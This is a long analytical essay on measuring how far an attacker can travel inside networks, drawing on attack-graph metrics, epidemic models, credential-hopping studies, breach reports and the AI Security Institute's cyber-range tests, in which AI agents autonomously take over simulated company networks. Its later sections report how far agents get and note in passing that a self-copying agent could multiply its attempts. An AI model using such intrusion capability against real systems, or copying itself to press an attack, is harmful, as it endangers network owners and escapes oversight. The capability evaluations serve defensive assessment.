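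They tried the measures on a real network of more than a hundred workstations with about 700 users, taking a snapshot every day for 13 months from June 1995. They looked for 13 common kinds of weakness and did not try to have them fixed. The journal version, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (1999), covers nearly two years. Across two targets, the shortest path changed only three times in the 13 months. The number of paths fluctuated and was a poor warning sign, because many new paths barely changed an attacker's effort. The total-memory measure behaved as they expected, but they couldn't compute it when there were too many paths.

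In early March 1996, the shortest path to full control of the system became much shorter. For some time afterwards, the total-memory effort almost equalled the length of that path. This supports defining access distance by the easiest route, at least when one route is far easier than the rest.

The numbers deserve little trust. Ortalo and colleagues sorted the steps into four levels of difficulty, each ten times harder than the last, and called the assignments "rather arbitrary". They also said that nobody could check the measure directly, because attacks on real systems were too rare and attacks by hired testers would not necessarily resemble them. Instead, they tested whether the measure moved in a sensible direction when a weakness appeared or disappeared. Ortalo and Deswarte also applied the method to a medium-size bank agency in *Quantitative Evaluation of Information System Security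 Experimented in a Bank Organization*.

Some steps in the privilege graph take no effort, and Ortalo and colleagues called them "instantaneous". The superuser of a Unix system, the account that bypasses its access controls, can take over any other user's privileges at once. To measure how well the administrators' shared data was protected, the researchers had to remove the arrows for these steps, or the result would have included the ways of becoming superuser. An attacker who reaches that account has no access distance left to anything else on the system, and the gradient drops to zero.

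### Counting unknown flaws

Attack graphs traditionally contain only known weaknesses, but a network with none may still be open to a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use before the defenders know it exists. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed k-zero-day safety to deal with this, and the 2013 paper is a fuller version. They assume, pessimistically, that nobody can measure how likely an unknown flaw is, so they count the smallest number of different unknown flaws, k, that an attacker would need to reach a given asset.

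Their toy example has two machines behind a firewall. Both run the same remote-login program, the first also runs a web server, and the firewall blocks incoming requests to the second. Neither machine has a known flaw, so a conventional scan rates the network as secure however its owner sets up the first machine. If the login program on the first machine accepts requests from anyone, an attacker can get through both machines with one unknown flaw in that program, and k is 1. If it accepts requests only from chosen addresses, the attacker needs two different unknown flaws on every route, and k is 2.

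The definition counts a flaw once, however often the attacker uses it, so ten barriers that all depend on the same product could add only 1 to k. An attacker who can reuse a method has to develop it only once, which k reflects and the formula n/p leaves out. Wang and colleagues therefore list greater diversity among an organisation's programs as a way to increase k, along with firewalls, isolation and removing unneeded services. They describe known but unpatched flaws as shortcuts, because an attacker can use them in place of unknown ones.

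None of these measures is certain to help. In the toy example with restricted access, replacing one login program with a different product leaves k at 2, because every route already needs two different flaws. Isolating the login program on the second machine, so that taking it over no longer gives full control, raises k by 1.

Wang and colleagues justify the count by arguing that an attacker is much less likely to have several unknown flaws available at once, since each stops working once somebody discloses and fixes it. If an attacker had a 10 percent chance of holding a usable flaw in any one product, and the chances were independent, her chance of reaching a target would be 10 percent at k = 1 and 0.1 percent at k = 3. Independence is doubtful, though, because an agency that has found one flaw probably has the staff to find others. Wang and colleagues say their metric doesn't depend on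 it.

Because k counts flaws and not the cost of finding them, a network with k = 3 would still have k = 3 if finding a flaw became ten times cheaper. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring a larger k when more unknown flaws are available. They also proved that computing k exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network, although checking whether k reaches a small fixed threshold is manageable. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues add in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the method assumes a complete attack graph.

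### A precedent from epidemics

Epidemiologists had a similar problem with geographic distance when air travel scattered diseases that had once spread across maps in recognisable waves. *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena* (Brockmann and Helbing, 2013) replaced it with an "effective distance" based on passenger traffic among 4,069 airports. If a fraction P of the travellers leaving one place go to another, the effective distance between them is 1 − log P, so heavy traffic makes places close. For places without a direct flight, it is the total effective distance along the shortest connecting route.

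For instance, if an airport sends 1 percent of its passengers directly to a small town, its distance from the town is 5.6, using natural logarithms. If it sends half of them to a hub, and the hub sends 10 percent of its passengers to the town, the two legs are 1.7 and 3.3, so the route through the hub is shorter, at 5.0.

They used a logarithm because probabilities along a route multiply while lengths should add. Manitz, Kneib and colleagues (2014), in *Origin Detection During Food-borne Disease Outbreaks*, add that the constant 1 makes a route with more legs longer even if every leg is certain. In a simulated epidemic starting in Hong Kong, geographic distance explained 34 percent of the variation in arrival times and effective distance 97 percent. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, geographic distance explained about 4 percent, while arrival times rose roughly linearly with effective distance.

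The logarithm suits barriers too. If a barrier that an attacker passes with probability p has length −log p, ten barriers at p = 0.5 have a total length D of 6.93, and each further barrier at the same p adds 0.69. When every failure leads to eviction, the attacker needs on average e^D runs from the outside, or 1,024 here, and (e^D − 1)/(1 − p) attempts at individual barriers, or 2,046. Distance therefore grows linearly with the number of barriers, and the attacker's expected effort grows exponentially with distance.

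For an epidemic, arrival time grows only in proportion to distance, because the number of infected people multiplies. If cases double every three days, halving the traffic on a route delays the disease by about three days. An attacker whose attempts multiplied would benefit in the same way. At one attempt a day, 2,046 attempts take more than five years. If the number doubled every day, as it might for an AI agent that could keep copying itself, they would take eleven days. This ignores the cost of the copies and the likelihood that a defender would notice a thousand attempts in one day.

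Iannelli, Koher and colleagues (2016) later found, in *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks*, that using the shortest path alone makes predicted arrival times too late, because a disease takes many routes at once. In simulations of an epidemic starting from São Paulo's main airport, counting all possible walks through the network raised the fit with arrival times from 0.96 to 0.99. In their formula, two separate routes of length 6.93 combine to a distance of 6.24, so a second route of equal length shortens the distance by only one barrier. An attacker benefits less than a disease does, because she must spend effort on each route she tries.

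According to a press release from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, Helbing believed the theory would also help to explain the spread of computer viruses. The theory fits a virus that infects whatever it can reach better than it fits an intruder who has one target and faces a defender who responds.

### Where access distance fails as a distance

Access distance can differ by direction, so it isn't a distance in the strict mathematical sense. The firewall in Wang and colleagues' example lets every outgoing request through but blocks incoming ones to the second machine, so the way out is short and the way in is long. Brockmann and Helbing call their measure a "quasi-distance" for this reason and compare it to a road network with one-way streets. Burgess (2022), in *On The Scale Dependence and Spacetime Dimension of the Internet*, measured the internet by counting hops between devices, but warned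 that it may be "presumptuous" to treat all devices as alike and all links as two-way.

A distance must also obey the triangle inequality: going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Access distance breaks this rule when it is measured in attempts under eviction. The attacker faces 2,046 attempts for ten barriers, but only 62 for each half of the route measured separately, because the separate figure for the second half applies only if she can always return to the middle. Measuring length by −log p restores the rule, but defenders budget in attempts, hours and dollars.

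Access distance also depends on who the attacker is. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023) adds an arrow to the attacker's copy of the attack graph for a flaw that only she knows, so she and the defender measure different distances across the same network. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) simulated a defender who could inspect only some of the points in the graph, for example 75 percent, against an attacker who knew all of them. The defence performed worse than with full knowledge. Ortalo and colleagues wanted a measure that depended only on the system, not on whether its attackers were lazy or competent, but their notion of effort includes the attacker's tools and computing power.

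There is a similar dispute about epidemics. Brockmann and Helbing reported that their distances barely depended on the features of the disease. By contrast, *Topological data analysis of contagion maps for examining spreading processes on networks* (2014) modeled people who adopt something only once enough of their contacts have, and found that the shape of the spread depended strongly on how many contacts that took. Similarly, which parts of a network are close may depend on whether an attacker has a copied program or a single stolen password.

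The weights also change with time. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) lets the difficulty of each step vary as attack tools and patches appear, so an attacker's distance to a target can shrink or grow even when nobody changes the network.

Finally, the distance from a machine depends on what the attacker has already stolen. The distance is well defined again only if each point in the graph represents everything the attacker holds, as in Ortalo and colleagues' model of an attacker with total memory. The number of points then grows exponentially with the number of accounts, and 20 accounts already give more than a million possible combinations.

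## What real networks and breach records show

How quickly an attacker's strength falls in practice depends on how many barriers an organisation has and how many shortcuts lead around them. Organisations rarely share this information because it would help attackers. The measurements below cover one very large organisation, a US government laboratory, two networks of a few hundred machines and a public store of software. Breach records cover thousands of organisations but contain much less detail about each.

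### Chains of logins inside one organisation

A computer often stores a user's credential at login so that the user doesn't have to enter a password again for every file or printer. An intruder who controls that computer can use the credential wherever the user has rights. If the user administers other machines, the intruder can take those over too, find more credentials there and repeat the process. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) called this an "identity snowball attack" and measured how far one could spread in an unnamed organisation.

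Dunagan and colleagues used data from eight and a half days in March 2007 to draw a graph of 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, which are sets of accounts that share the same rights. About 4.5 million arrows connected them. An arrow from a machine to an account means that the account logged in there, and an arrow from an account to a machine means that the account administers it. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those with a login during that time and followed the arrows from each. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines. They kept the higher counts confidential.

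They also estimated how long this would take, assuming in the defender's favour that credentials disappear right after each login and that nobody ever repeats a login. They started from 100 random machines in the organisation, which was very large. In the median case, the intruder could still reach more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

The Heat-ray program searches for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into separate parts. It proposes changes, an administrator accepts or rejects them, and the program uses the answers to estimate which other changes the administrator would accept. The number of starting machines that led to more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453 after one round and to 41 after ten.

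The first round had only 78 changes. Nine of them took administrator rights away from overly large groups, and the other 69 changed automated scripts that used a powerful account to log in to many machines. Rules of thumb did worse. Letting each powerful account log in to only one machine left 776 of the 1,000 starting points dangerous. Taking rights away from groups that had both many members and many machines left 503, and doing both left 240. A small number of shortcuts therefore caused much of the exposure, but finding them required a view of the whole network.

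All these reductions are calculations on a graph. Dunagan and colleagues assumed that an intruder could use every administrator right she stole, although they noted that firewalls would sometimes stop her. They left out defenders who notice her, and also software flaws, which would extend her reach. They worked for Microsoft, which makes Windows. They expected many other organisations to be similarly exposed, but had analysed only one in detail.

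### A threshold at Los Alamos

Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014), in *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, studied nine months of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where they worked. The records cover 708 million successful logins by 11,362 users on 22,284 computers. Unlike Heat-ray's graph, which includes every administrator right, the Los Alamos graph includes only logins that happened, so it misses machines that an administrator could have entered but didn't.

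The study focused on two ten-hour workdays, each with about 10,000 computers and more than 8,000 users. Only one user logged in on about 9,000 of those computers, while a few computers had more than 1,000 users. The study measured the size of the largest connected component, the largest set of computers and users linked by chains of shared logins. An intruder anywhere in that set could, in principle, reach the rest of it.

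Hagberg and colleagues then replayed the records with a limit on how many users' credentials each computer could store. A full computer dropped its oldest credential when a new user logged in. The largest component shrank steadily as they lowered the limit, but cutting it to less than a tenth of its original size required a limit of two, which they thought was probably impractical. When they also limited how many computers each user could be logged in to at once, the largest component jumped from 26 computers and 34 users with both limits at three to 1,476 computers and 962 users with both at five.

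A theorem about random graphs explains the jump. Suppose each of n computers stores the credentials of d users, drawn at random from m users. An intruder who arrives with one credential finds d − 1 others, each of which works on about nd/m machines, so each machine she takes over leads to about d(d − 1)n/m new ones. Her chain soon dies out if this number is below 1, and can grow to cover a large part of the network if it is above 1. Hagberg and colleagues used 1,000 computers, roughly the number with more than one user, and 10,000 users. That gives 0.6 for a limit of three stored credentials and 1.2 for a limit of four. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for the number of people each patient infects.

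In a network near the threshold, one or two more stored credentials per machine can let an intruder who would have been stuck near her foothold go almost anywhere, a jump that Boulding's straight line does not have.

In the laboratory's real network, the jump predicted by the theory disappeared without a limit on users, because a few users log in to so many computers that they join the pieces together. Hagberg and colleagues had also removed the central login servers from the data, since every user contacts them constantly, so the graph leaves out some of the most connected machines. They ignored the order of logins and assumed that people would behave the same way under the limits, although they would have to log in again more often. The laboratory had no product to sell, and it published the data so that others could check and extend the work.

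Looking at machines one by one doesn't reveal which matter most. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) simulated an intruder moving between machines with stolen credentials. The systems most useful to the intruder were often unremarkable individually, but their connections gave wide access across the network.

### What segmentation changed in two small networks

Heat-ray and the Los Alamos experiment reduced reach by removing credentials and rights, whereas segmentation reduces it by blocking traffic. Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, evaluated a fine-grained version, with software firewalls around each small group of machines that let through only the traffic a service needs. They compared two networks before and after segmentation, a university's with 300 machines and a care organisation's with 238. For the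 university, they also built an attack graph from a scan for known software flaws.

| University network | Before segmentation | After segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed connections between machines | 90,000 | 4,045 |
| Average hops from one machine to another | 1 | 2.14 |
| Most hops needed between connected machines | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs of machines with no route at all | 0% | 5.6% |
| Shortest attack paths in the attack graph | about 1.6 million | 3,455 |
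| Average length of those paths | 5 | 10 |
| Length of the very shortest path | 2 | 2 |

Basta and colleagues filled in the "before" column of connections by assuming, not measuring, that every machine could reach every other on every port (the numbered channels on which programs accept traffic). If the university already had some internal firewalls, segmentation removed fewer connections than the table suggests. One of the four authors worked for ditno, a company that sells this kind of segmentation.

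The most surprising result is that only 5.6 percent of pairs of machines at the university lost every route. Segmentation removed more than 95 percent of the direct connections, but an intruder could still get from almost any machine there to almost any other by passing through one or two in between. At the care organisation, 27.3 percent of pairs lost every route. Basta and colleagues attribute the difference to the university's larger number of management services, such as the servers for accounts, backups and clocks. Almost every machine has to connect to these servers, so they remain within a few steps of the rest of the network.

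In the previous section's model, if an intruder has an even chance of passing each barrier, the second hop doubles the expected number of attempts when nobody notices the failures and triples it when every failure leads to eviction. The benefit of this segmentation therefore depends on whether anyone monitors the new borders.

In the university's attack graph, segmentation cut the number of shortest attack paths by 99.7 percent. The very shortest path stayed the same length, so an attacker who knew the network well enough to find it would have been no worse off. Basta and colleagues also calculated the probability that an attacker compromises each machine, which fell by only about 20 percent on average. On one machine it fell from 0.8 to 0.64, as segmentation made the machine's four known flaws harder to reach but did not remove them. Path length also isn't a count of barriers, because an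 attack graph can include several points for one hop.

Basta and colleagues reject an earlier measure, the time an attacker takes to cross a simulated network, because it depends on the attacker's skill. For Boulding's question, that dependence is an advantage. Neither of the two networks in their own study had an attacker in it.

### Software packages and cloud accounts

Some of the shortest distances in cyberspace are between organisations. JavaScript programmers share code through npm, a public store of packages. A package usually depends on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, and npm installs them all automatically. Each dependency is a trust link, because installed code runs with the rights of whoever installed it.

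Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, mapped 676,539 npm packages and the 199,327 people who could publish new versions of them, up to April 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting about 80 others, published by about 40 people. The average number of direct dependencies had grown only from 1.3 in 2011 to 2.8 in 2018, but indirect dependencies had multiplied. Each of the five most widely used packages had between 134,774 and 166,086 others depending on it, directly or indirectly, which was about a fifth to a quarter of all npm packages. An attacker who controlled 20 well-chosen publishers' accounts could reach more than half.

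In July 2018, an attacker used a publisher's stolen credentials to release a malicious version of a popular package. Zimmermann and colleagues found 347 packages with greater reach than that one when they included tools that programmers use during development. One login could therefore get an attacker who would accept any victim past the outer barriers of very many organisations.

They then calculated what checks on the store might achieve. Vetting about 140 publishers would halve the risk from stolen accounts. Vetting the code of the 300 packages that others depend on most would halve the average number of unvetted packages a user has to trust, and vetting 1,500 would cut it to a tenth. But new versions appear constantly, and a single new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would give reviewers more than 100,000 changed lines to read.

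Reach is an upper limit on harm, partly because many programmers lock their software to particular versions, which can keep out a malicious release but also delays repairs. Zimmermann and colleagues counted packages, not organisations, so their figures don't measure how many companies an attacker could enter or how far she would get inside them. One of them worked for r2c, which made automatic code-checking tools, a remedy the paper discusses. The map is now more than eight years old. In a survey, *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), npm developers still named widely used but abandoned packages as a threat, along with the need to trust several stores at once. Some also complained that security tools raise so many alerts that they can't pick out the real ones.

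Cloud services have added machine accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs. Recent work on these accounts describes shortcuts for attackers more often than it counts them. SpecterOps' *Taming the Attack Graph* (2025) gives the example of a security assessment for a client whose scanner raised an alert whenever programmers left passwords or keys in their code. The alerts collected credentials for many otherwise separate systems in one place, which a SpecterOps employee called a "credential watering hole". A tool meant to protect the client had therefore created a shortcut between its systems, and the testers needed only one type of credential from the alerts to reach their objective. SpecterOps sells software for mapping such shortcuts, so it benefits when customers believe they have many.

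Woods (2025), in *Detecting Azure Hybrid Machine Attack Paths Graph Theory*, extended the data from one of these mapping tools to show hidden links between a company's on-site machines and their identities in Microsoft's cloud. A graph like Heat-ray's, drawn only for the office network, would omit those links and overstate the distance.

According to XM Cyber's *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get In* (2026), Verizon, the American telecommunications company, modelled the real environments of many organisations as graphs of users, groups, permissions and trust relationships, and traced routes from a foothold to powerful accounts. XM Cyber concluded that the most exposed organisations were so because of permissions, not missing software updates. That fits Heat-ray's result from 2007, though XM Cyber also makes its money from finding such routes.

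### Breaches that came through third parties

Unlike graphs of where an attacker could go, breach records show some of the places attackers went. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which someone obtained data without permission. Third parties were involved in 48 percent of the breaches. That share had already doubled the year before, from 15 to 30 percent, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

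If the number of other breaches stayed constant, a rise from 30 to 48 percent would mean that breaches involving third parties more than doubled, from 30 to about 65 for every 70 others. The share could also have risen because other breaches became rarer or because Verizon received a different mix of cases. Verizon links the increase to organisations' growing reliance on others for both services and software, so the category may include flaws in purchased programs as well as trust links such as the soft-drink bottler's remote connection for repairs.

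The share of breaches that come through suppliers also doesn't measure how easy that route is. If half of all attempted attacks went through suppliers, suppliers would account for about half of the breaches even if that route were no easier than the others. Measuring how much easier it is would require the number of failed attempts on each route, which breach records don't contain.

Verizon's data come from almost a hundred contributors, including firms that investigate breaches, police forces and insurance companies. The data include only what somebody noticed and passed on, and Verizon says secrecy often leaves it without specific details of an incident. Verizon sells security services, and some contributors have an interest in particular findings. SAFE Security, for example, helps its customers manage third-party risk, and its page on the subject, *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), uses the 48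 percent figure as its headline.

### How long intruders stay

The security company Mandiant tracks "dwell time", the time between an intruder's entry and detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage cases was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of investigations, up from 43 percent.

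Suppose the intruder in the model makes one attempt a day, gets past a barrier on half of her attempts, and goes unnoticed until the median day of detection. A typical intruder then passes seven barriers in 14 days, and a typical spy passes 61 in 122 days. Few networks have 61 barriers in a row, so a spy who stays that long has time to reach nearly anything she can reach at all. Halving the spy's time would still leave her enough, but halving the 14 days could stop the other intruder before she reaches a deep target.

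But dwell time doesn't measure how long an attacker needs to reach a target. A criminal who locks a company's files and demands a ransom reveals herself, so her dwell time ends when she succeeds. A spy may reach what she wants in a week and then read it for months. Kutscher also describes intruders who control the devices at a network's edge, such as routers and the gateways through which staff connect from home. These devices are part of the barrier, but intruders can use them to read passing data and passwords without moving to any machine further inside. Intruders using one type of malware for such devices went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

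Attackers also hand their access to other groups. In 2022, the median time between a group's entry and this handoff was more than eight hours. In 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. An earlier compromise was the way in for 30 percent of ransomware cases, twice the share in 2024. The second group never has to cross the outer barriers itself, so its effort is weak evidence of how hard those barriers are to pass.

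Mandiant's clients are organisations that discovered an intrusion, or were told of one, and then paid for an investigation. The data therefore omit undetected intrusions, which are likely to be the longest. The median also depends on the mix of clients each year. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to 14 days to the number of long intrusions it handled in 2025, many of them on poorly monitored edge devices. The median could therefore have risen even if the average company had become no slower at detection. Mandiant also sells investigations and security advice, so it has a commercial reason to stress these dangers.

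None of these figures compares victims with segmented networks to victims without them. Insurers are in a good position to make that comparison, because they pay for losses and can ask customers how their networks are built. But if segmented companies claimed an average of 1 million dollars per breach and others claimed 2 million, the difference might come from something else the segmented companies do, such as employing people to watch their networks at night. An insurer would have to compare companies of similar size with similar monitoring, or follow the same companies before and after they segment.

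### What barriers cost their owner

Heat-ray gives the most detailed account of the administrators' side. Over ten rounds it made 9,000 proposals, and 1,745 met the rules that Dunagan and colleagues had set to avoid disrupting anyone's work. Many of the other links existed because somebody needed them. The researchers spent less than three hours on all ten rounds, including nearly half an hour waiting for the program, or about one second per proposal. That speed is possible only if general rules settle most cases.

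The hours leave out most of the labour. Dunagan and colleagues say that the systems for collecting the data took several person-years to build, and that even trivial changes take time, if only because an administrator has to check with everyone affected. Some changes needed little work. Rewriting one automated script so that it no longer exposed a powerful account took fewer than 20 lines of code. But a few accounts had to keep logging in to dozens of machines, and 41 of the 1,000 starting points were still dangerous at the end. Dunagan and colleagues doubted that anyone could bring the number to zero, because administrators have to log in somewhere.

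Segmentation also requires its owner to know which machines need to communicate with each other. Basta and colleagues write that companies have little confidence in their understanding of their own networks, and that few know every port on which their machines accept traffic. A border that is too strict blocks legitimate work. Segmentation products use machine learning to work out the rules from observed traffic, which saves labour but could make an existing shortcut permanent if the program treats it as normal. None of the studies above followed a segmentation project from budget to completion, so they can't show how many go over budget or end unfinished.

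Verizon's figures on smaller repairs suggest that such projects would be slow. When third parties' cloud accounts had missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, the third parties resolved half of the findings within a month, but only 23 percent of them resolved all of theirs. For weak passwords and wrongly set permissions, resolving half took almost eight months. Organisations also fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of software flaws that attackers already use, and the median repair took 43 days. Mandiant's median time to detect an intruder is a third as long.

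Whether segmentation saves money depends on which measure of its benefit is right. The bottler expected to lose 60,000 dollars a year from attacks through its remote connection. If segmenting the plant cost 30,000 dollars a year, the project would break even if attacks became 50 percent less likely to succeed. If they became 20 percent less likely to succeed, as the average compromise did in Basta and colleagues' calculation, the bottler would avoid only 12,000 dollars in losses, less than the project's cost. If they became 99.7 percent less likely, in line with the fall in attack paths, it would avoid almost the whole 60,000.

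## How deep AI agents get in test networks that nobody defends

Basta and colleagues, like Dunagan and colleagues before them, measured networks with no attacker in them. Breach records cover real attackers, whose skills and starting points differ from case to case. A cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises, avoids both problems. Testers can start the same attacker on the same machine ten times and record how far it gets. This suits AI agents, programs in which an AI model plans and carries out a long series of actions by itself, because every run can begin with an identical copy of the agent and the network.

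The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and has published results from three test networks that no security staff watched over.

### Thirty-two steps from a foothold

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four segments. AISI built a 32-step attack into it, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. The agent starts with access to the network, so it does not have to get past the firewall at the company's edge. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was the first model to finish the chain, which it did in 3 of 10 runs, and that it completed 22 steps on average.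 Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, came next with an average of 16.

In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

The range had no defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm, so nothing could evict them. This is the straight-line case of the cost model, in which an attacker keeps the access she has gained after each failure. An agent stops only when it runs out of budget or can't find a way forward.

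AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Agents completed more steps as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. The average of 22 steps therefore depends partly on the cap AISI chose.

According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, a separate AISI study found that no tested model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. The study also compared token use with the time human experts need, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. Tokens therefore grow roughly a thousandfold when the time grows 60-fold, so a task that takes a person twice as long would use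 about three times as many tokens. These figures are only orders of magnitude, but they suggest that token use may grow faster than in proportion to the time a person needs, even when nobody is defending.

AISI's tests on single tasks support this. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest self-contained tasks on every attempt, using no more than 2.5 million tokens each time. AISI estimates that each task would take an expert eight to twelve hours. The Last Ones took at least 12 times as many tokens for roughly twice the human time. Crossing a network may itself require extra tokens, because the agent has to find its way between machines and carry what it learns on each one to the next. But AISI had few human timings for its longest tasks, so its hour estimates could be well off.

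In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run at about 85 dollars for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, 46 dollars for GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. These are the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. GLM-5.2 got as far along the chain as Opus 4.5, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking.

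At these prices, one run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If V4-Pro had an independent 1 percent chance of finishing each run, 71 runs would give it a 51 percent chance of finishing at least once. But if there is a step it can't do at all, all 71 runs will fail. AISI says it can't tell from its curves whether an agent stalls because one step is too hard or because it can't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for Boulding's question because a step that is too hard is like a city wall, which stops an army however short its march, while losing track of a long plan is more like an army weakening as its supply lines lengthen.

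An agent may also benefit from somebody else's progress. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model using what a different model had already achieved on the same target, which saved time and money. Owners who only partly clean up after an intrusion may therefore leave the next attacker with a shorter access distance than the last one had.

### What the success rates imply for each step

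The success rates allow a rough estimate of how much each step lowers an agent's chance of success. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard, success at one has no effect on the next, and a run ends at the first step the agent can't get past within its budget. If the agent passes each step with probability p, it finishes the chain with probability p^32. Finishing 3 runs in 10 implies that p is 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3 percent, and finishing 6 in 10 implies about 98.4 percent.

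Small differences in p, the chance that the agent succeeds at each step, change its reach a great deal. Half of the runs would still be going after 18 steps at 96.3 percent, and after 43 steps at 98.4 percent. Reach more than doubles because the chance of failing at each step falls by more than half, from 3.7 to 1.6 percent. Each step stops a fixed share of the remaining runs, so reach follows the percentage version of Boulding's gradient rather than his straight line.

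The April results fit this calculation only loosely. With p at 96.3 percent, the average run should complete p + p^2 + ... + p^32 steps, or about 18, but AISI observed 22. The difference comes from the failed runs. The ten runs completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three finished runs, so the other seven averaged nearly 18 steps each. If all steps were equally hard, they would have averaged about 12. A few hard steps in the second half of the chain, or budgets that ran out there, would explain this better than the same chance of failure at every step.

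Setting p at 97.6 percent reproduces the average of 22 steps, but with that value 46 percent of runs should finish, and only 30 percent did. Ten runs are too few to rule out that value, because an agent with a 46 percent chance of finishing would finish three runs or fewer about a quarter of the time. They are also too few to establish that the May checkpoint was better at The Last Ones, because the results of two versions with the same 45 percent chance of finishing would differ by three runs or more about a quarter of the time.

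### Seven steps that were harder than thirty-two

AISI's second range makes the improvement easier to believe. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview couldn't finish it in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show a weakness in attacking industrial equipment. In May, the newer checkpoint became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

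The same calculation for both ranges gives very different results per step.

| Range and version of Mythos Preview | Steps | Runs finished | Implied chance of passing each step | Steps after which half of the runs have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | 32 | 3 of 10 | 96.3% | 18 |
| The Last Ones, May | 32 | 6 of 10 | 98.4% | 43 |
| Cooling Tower, May | 7 | 3 of 10 | 84.2% | 4 |

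The May checkpoint failed more often on Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, than on The Last Ones, which has 32. If the length of a route is the negative logarithm of the chance of completing it, as in the epidemic models, then for this checkpoint Cooling Tower has a length of 1.20, more than twice the 0.51 of The Last Ones. This is a good reason to weight barriers by difficulty when measuring access distance, although each length here comes from only ten runs.

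The number of steps an agent completes also differs from the number of barriers it crosses. The Last Ones has 32 steps but only four segments, so most steps don't cross a border between zones, and some consist of gathering information. Whoever designs a range decides what counts as one step and could have divided the same attack into 15 steps or 60. The results show how far agents got along particular chains that AISI designed, but not how much one more firewall would have hindered them, because AISI did not report running the same attack with and without it.

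Both ranges were also built to be beatable. AISI had put a chain of weaknesses in each, so an agent that kept looking was sure to find something. That isn't guaranteed in a network whose owner has removed the known weaknesses, and in April AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

### Three forests and no planted route

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one, Zero Energy. This range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately build an attack path into it.

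Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network as three directory forests, one each for the corporate side, management, and research and development. A directory forest is a self-contained set of Windows accounts and machines under one administration, and separate forests do not trust each other by default. The network had single sign-on for staff, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that looked for malicious activity. SpecterOps helped AISI build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, helped review its design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet's summary, adds that the NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route to the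 target.

The agents started on a machine with a network connection but no account in any of the forests. AISI told them only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | 429 dollars |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 168 dollars |

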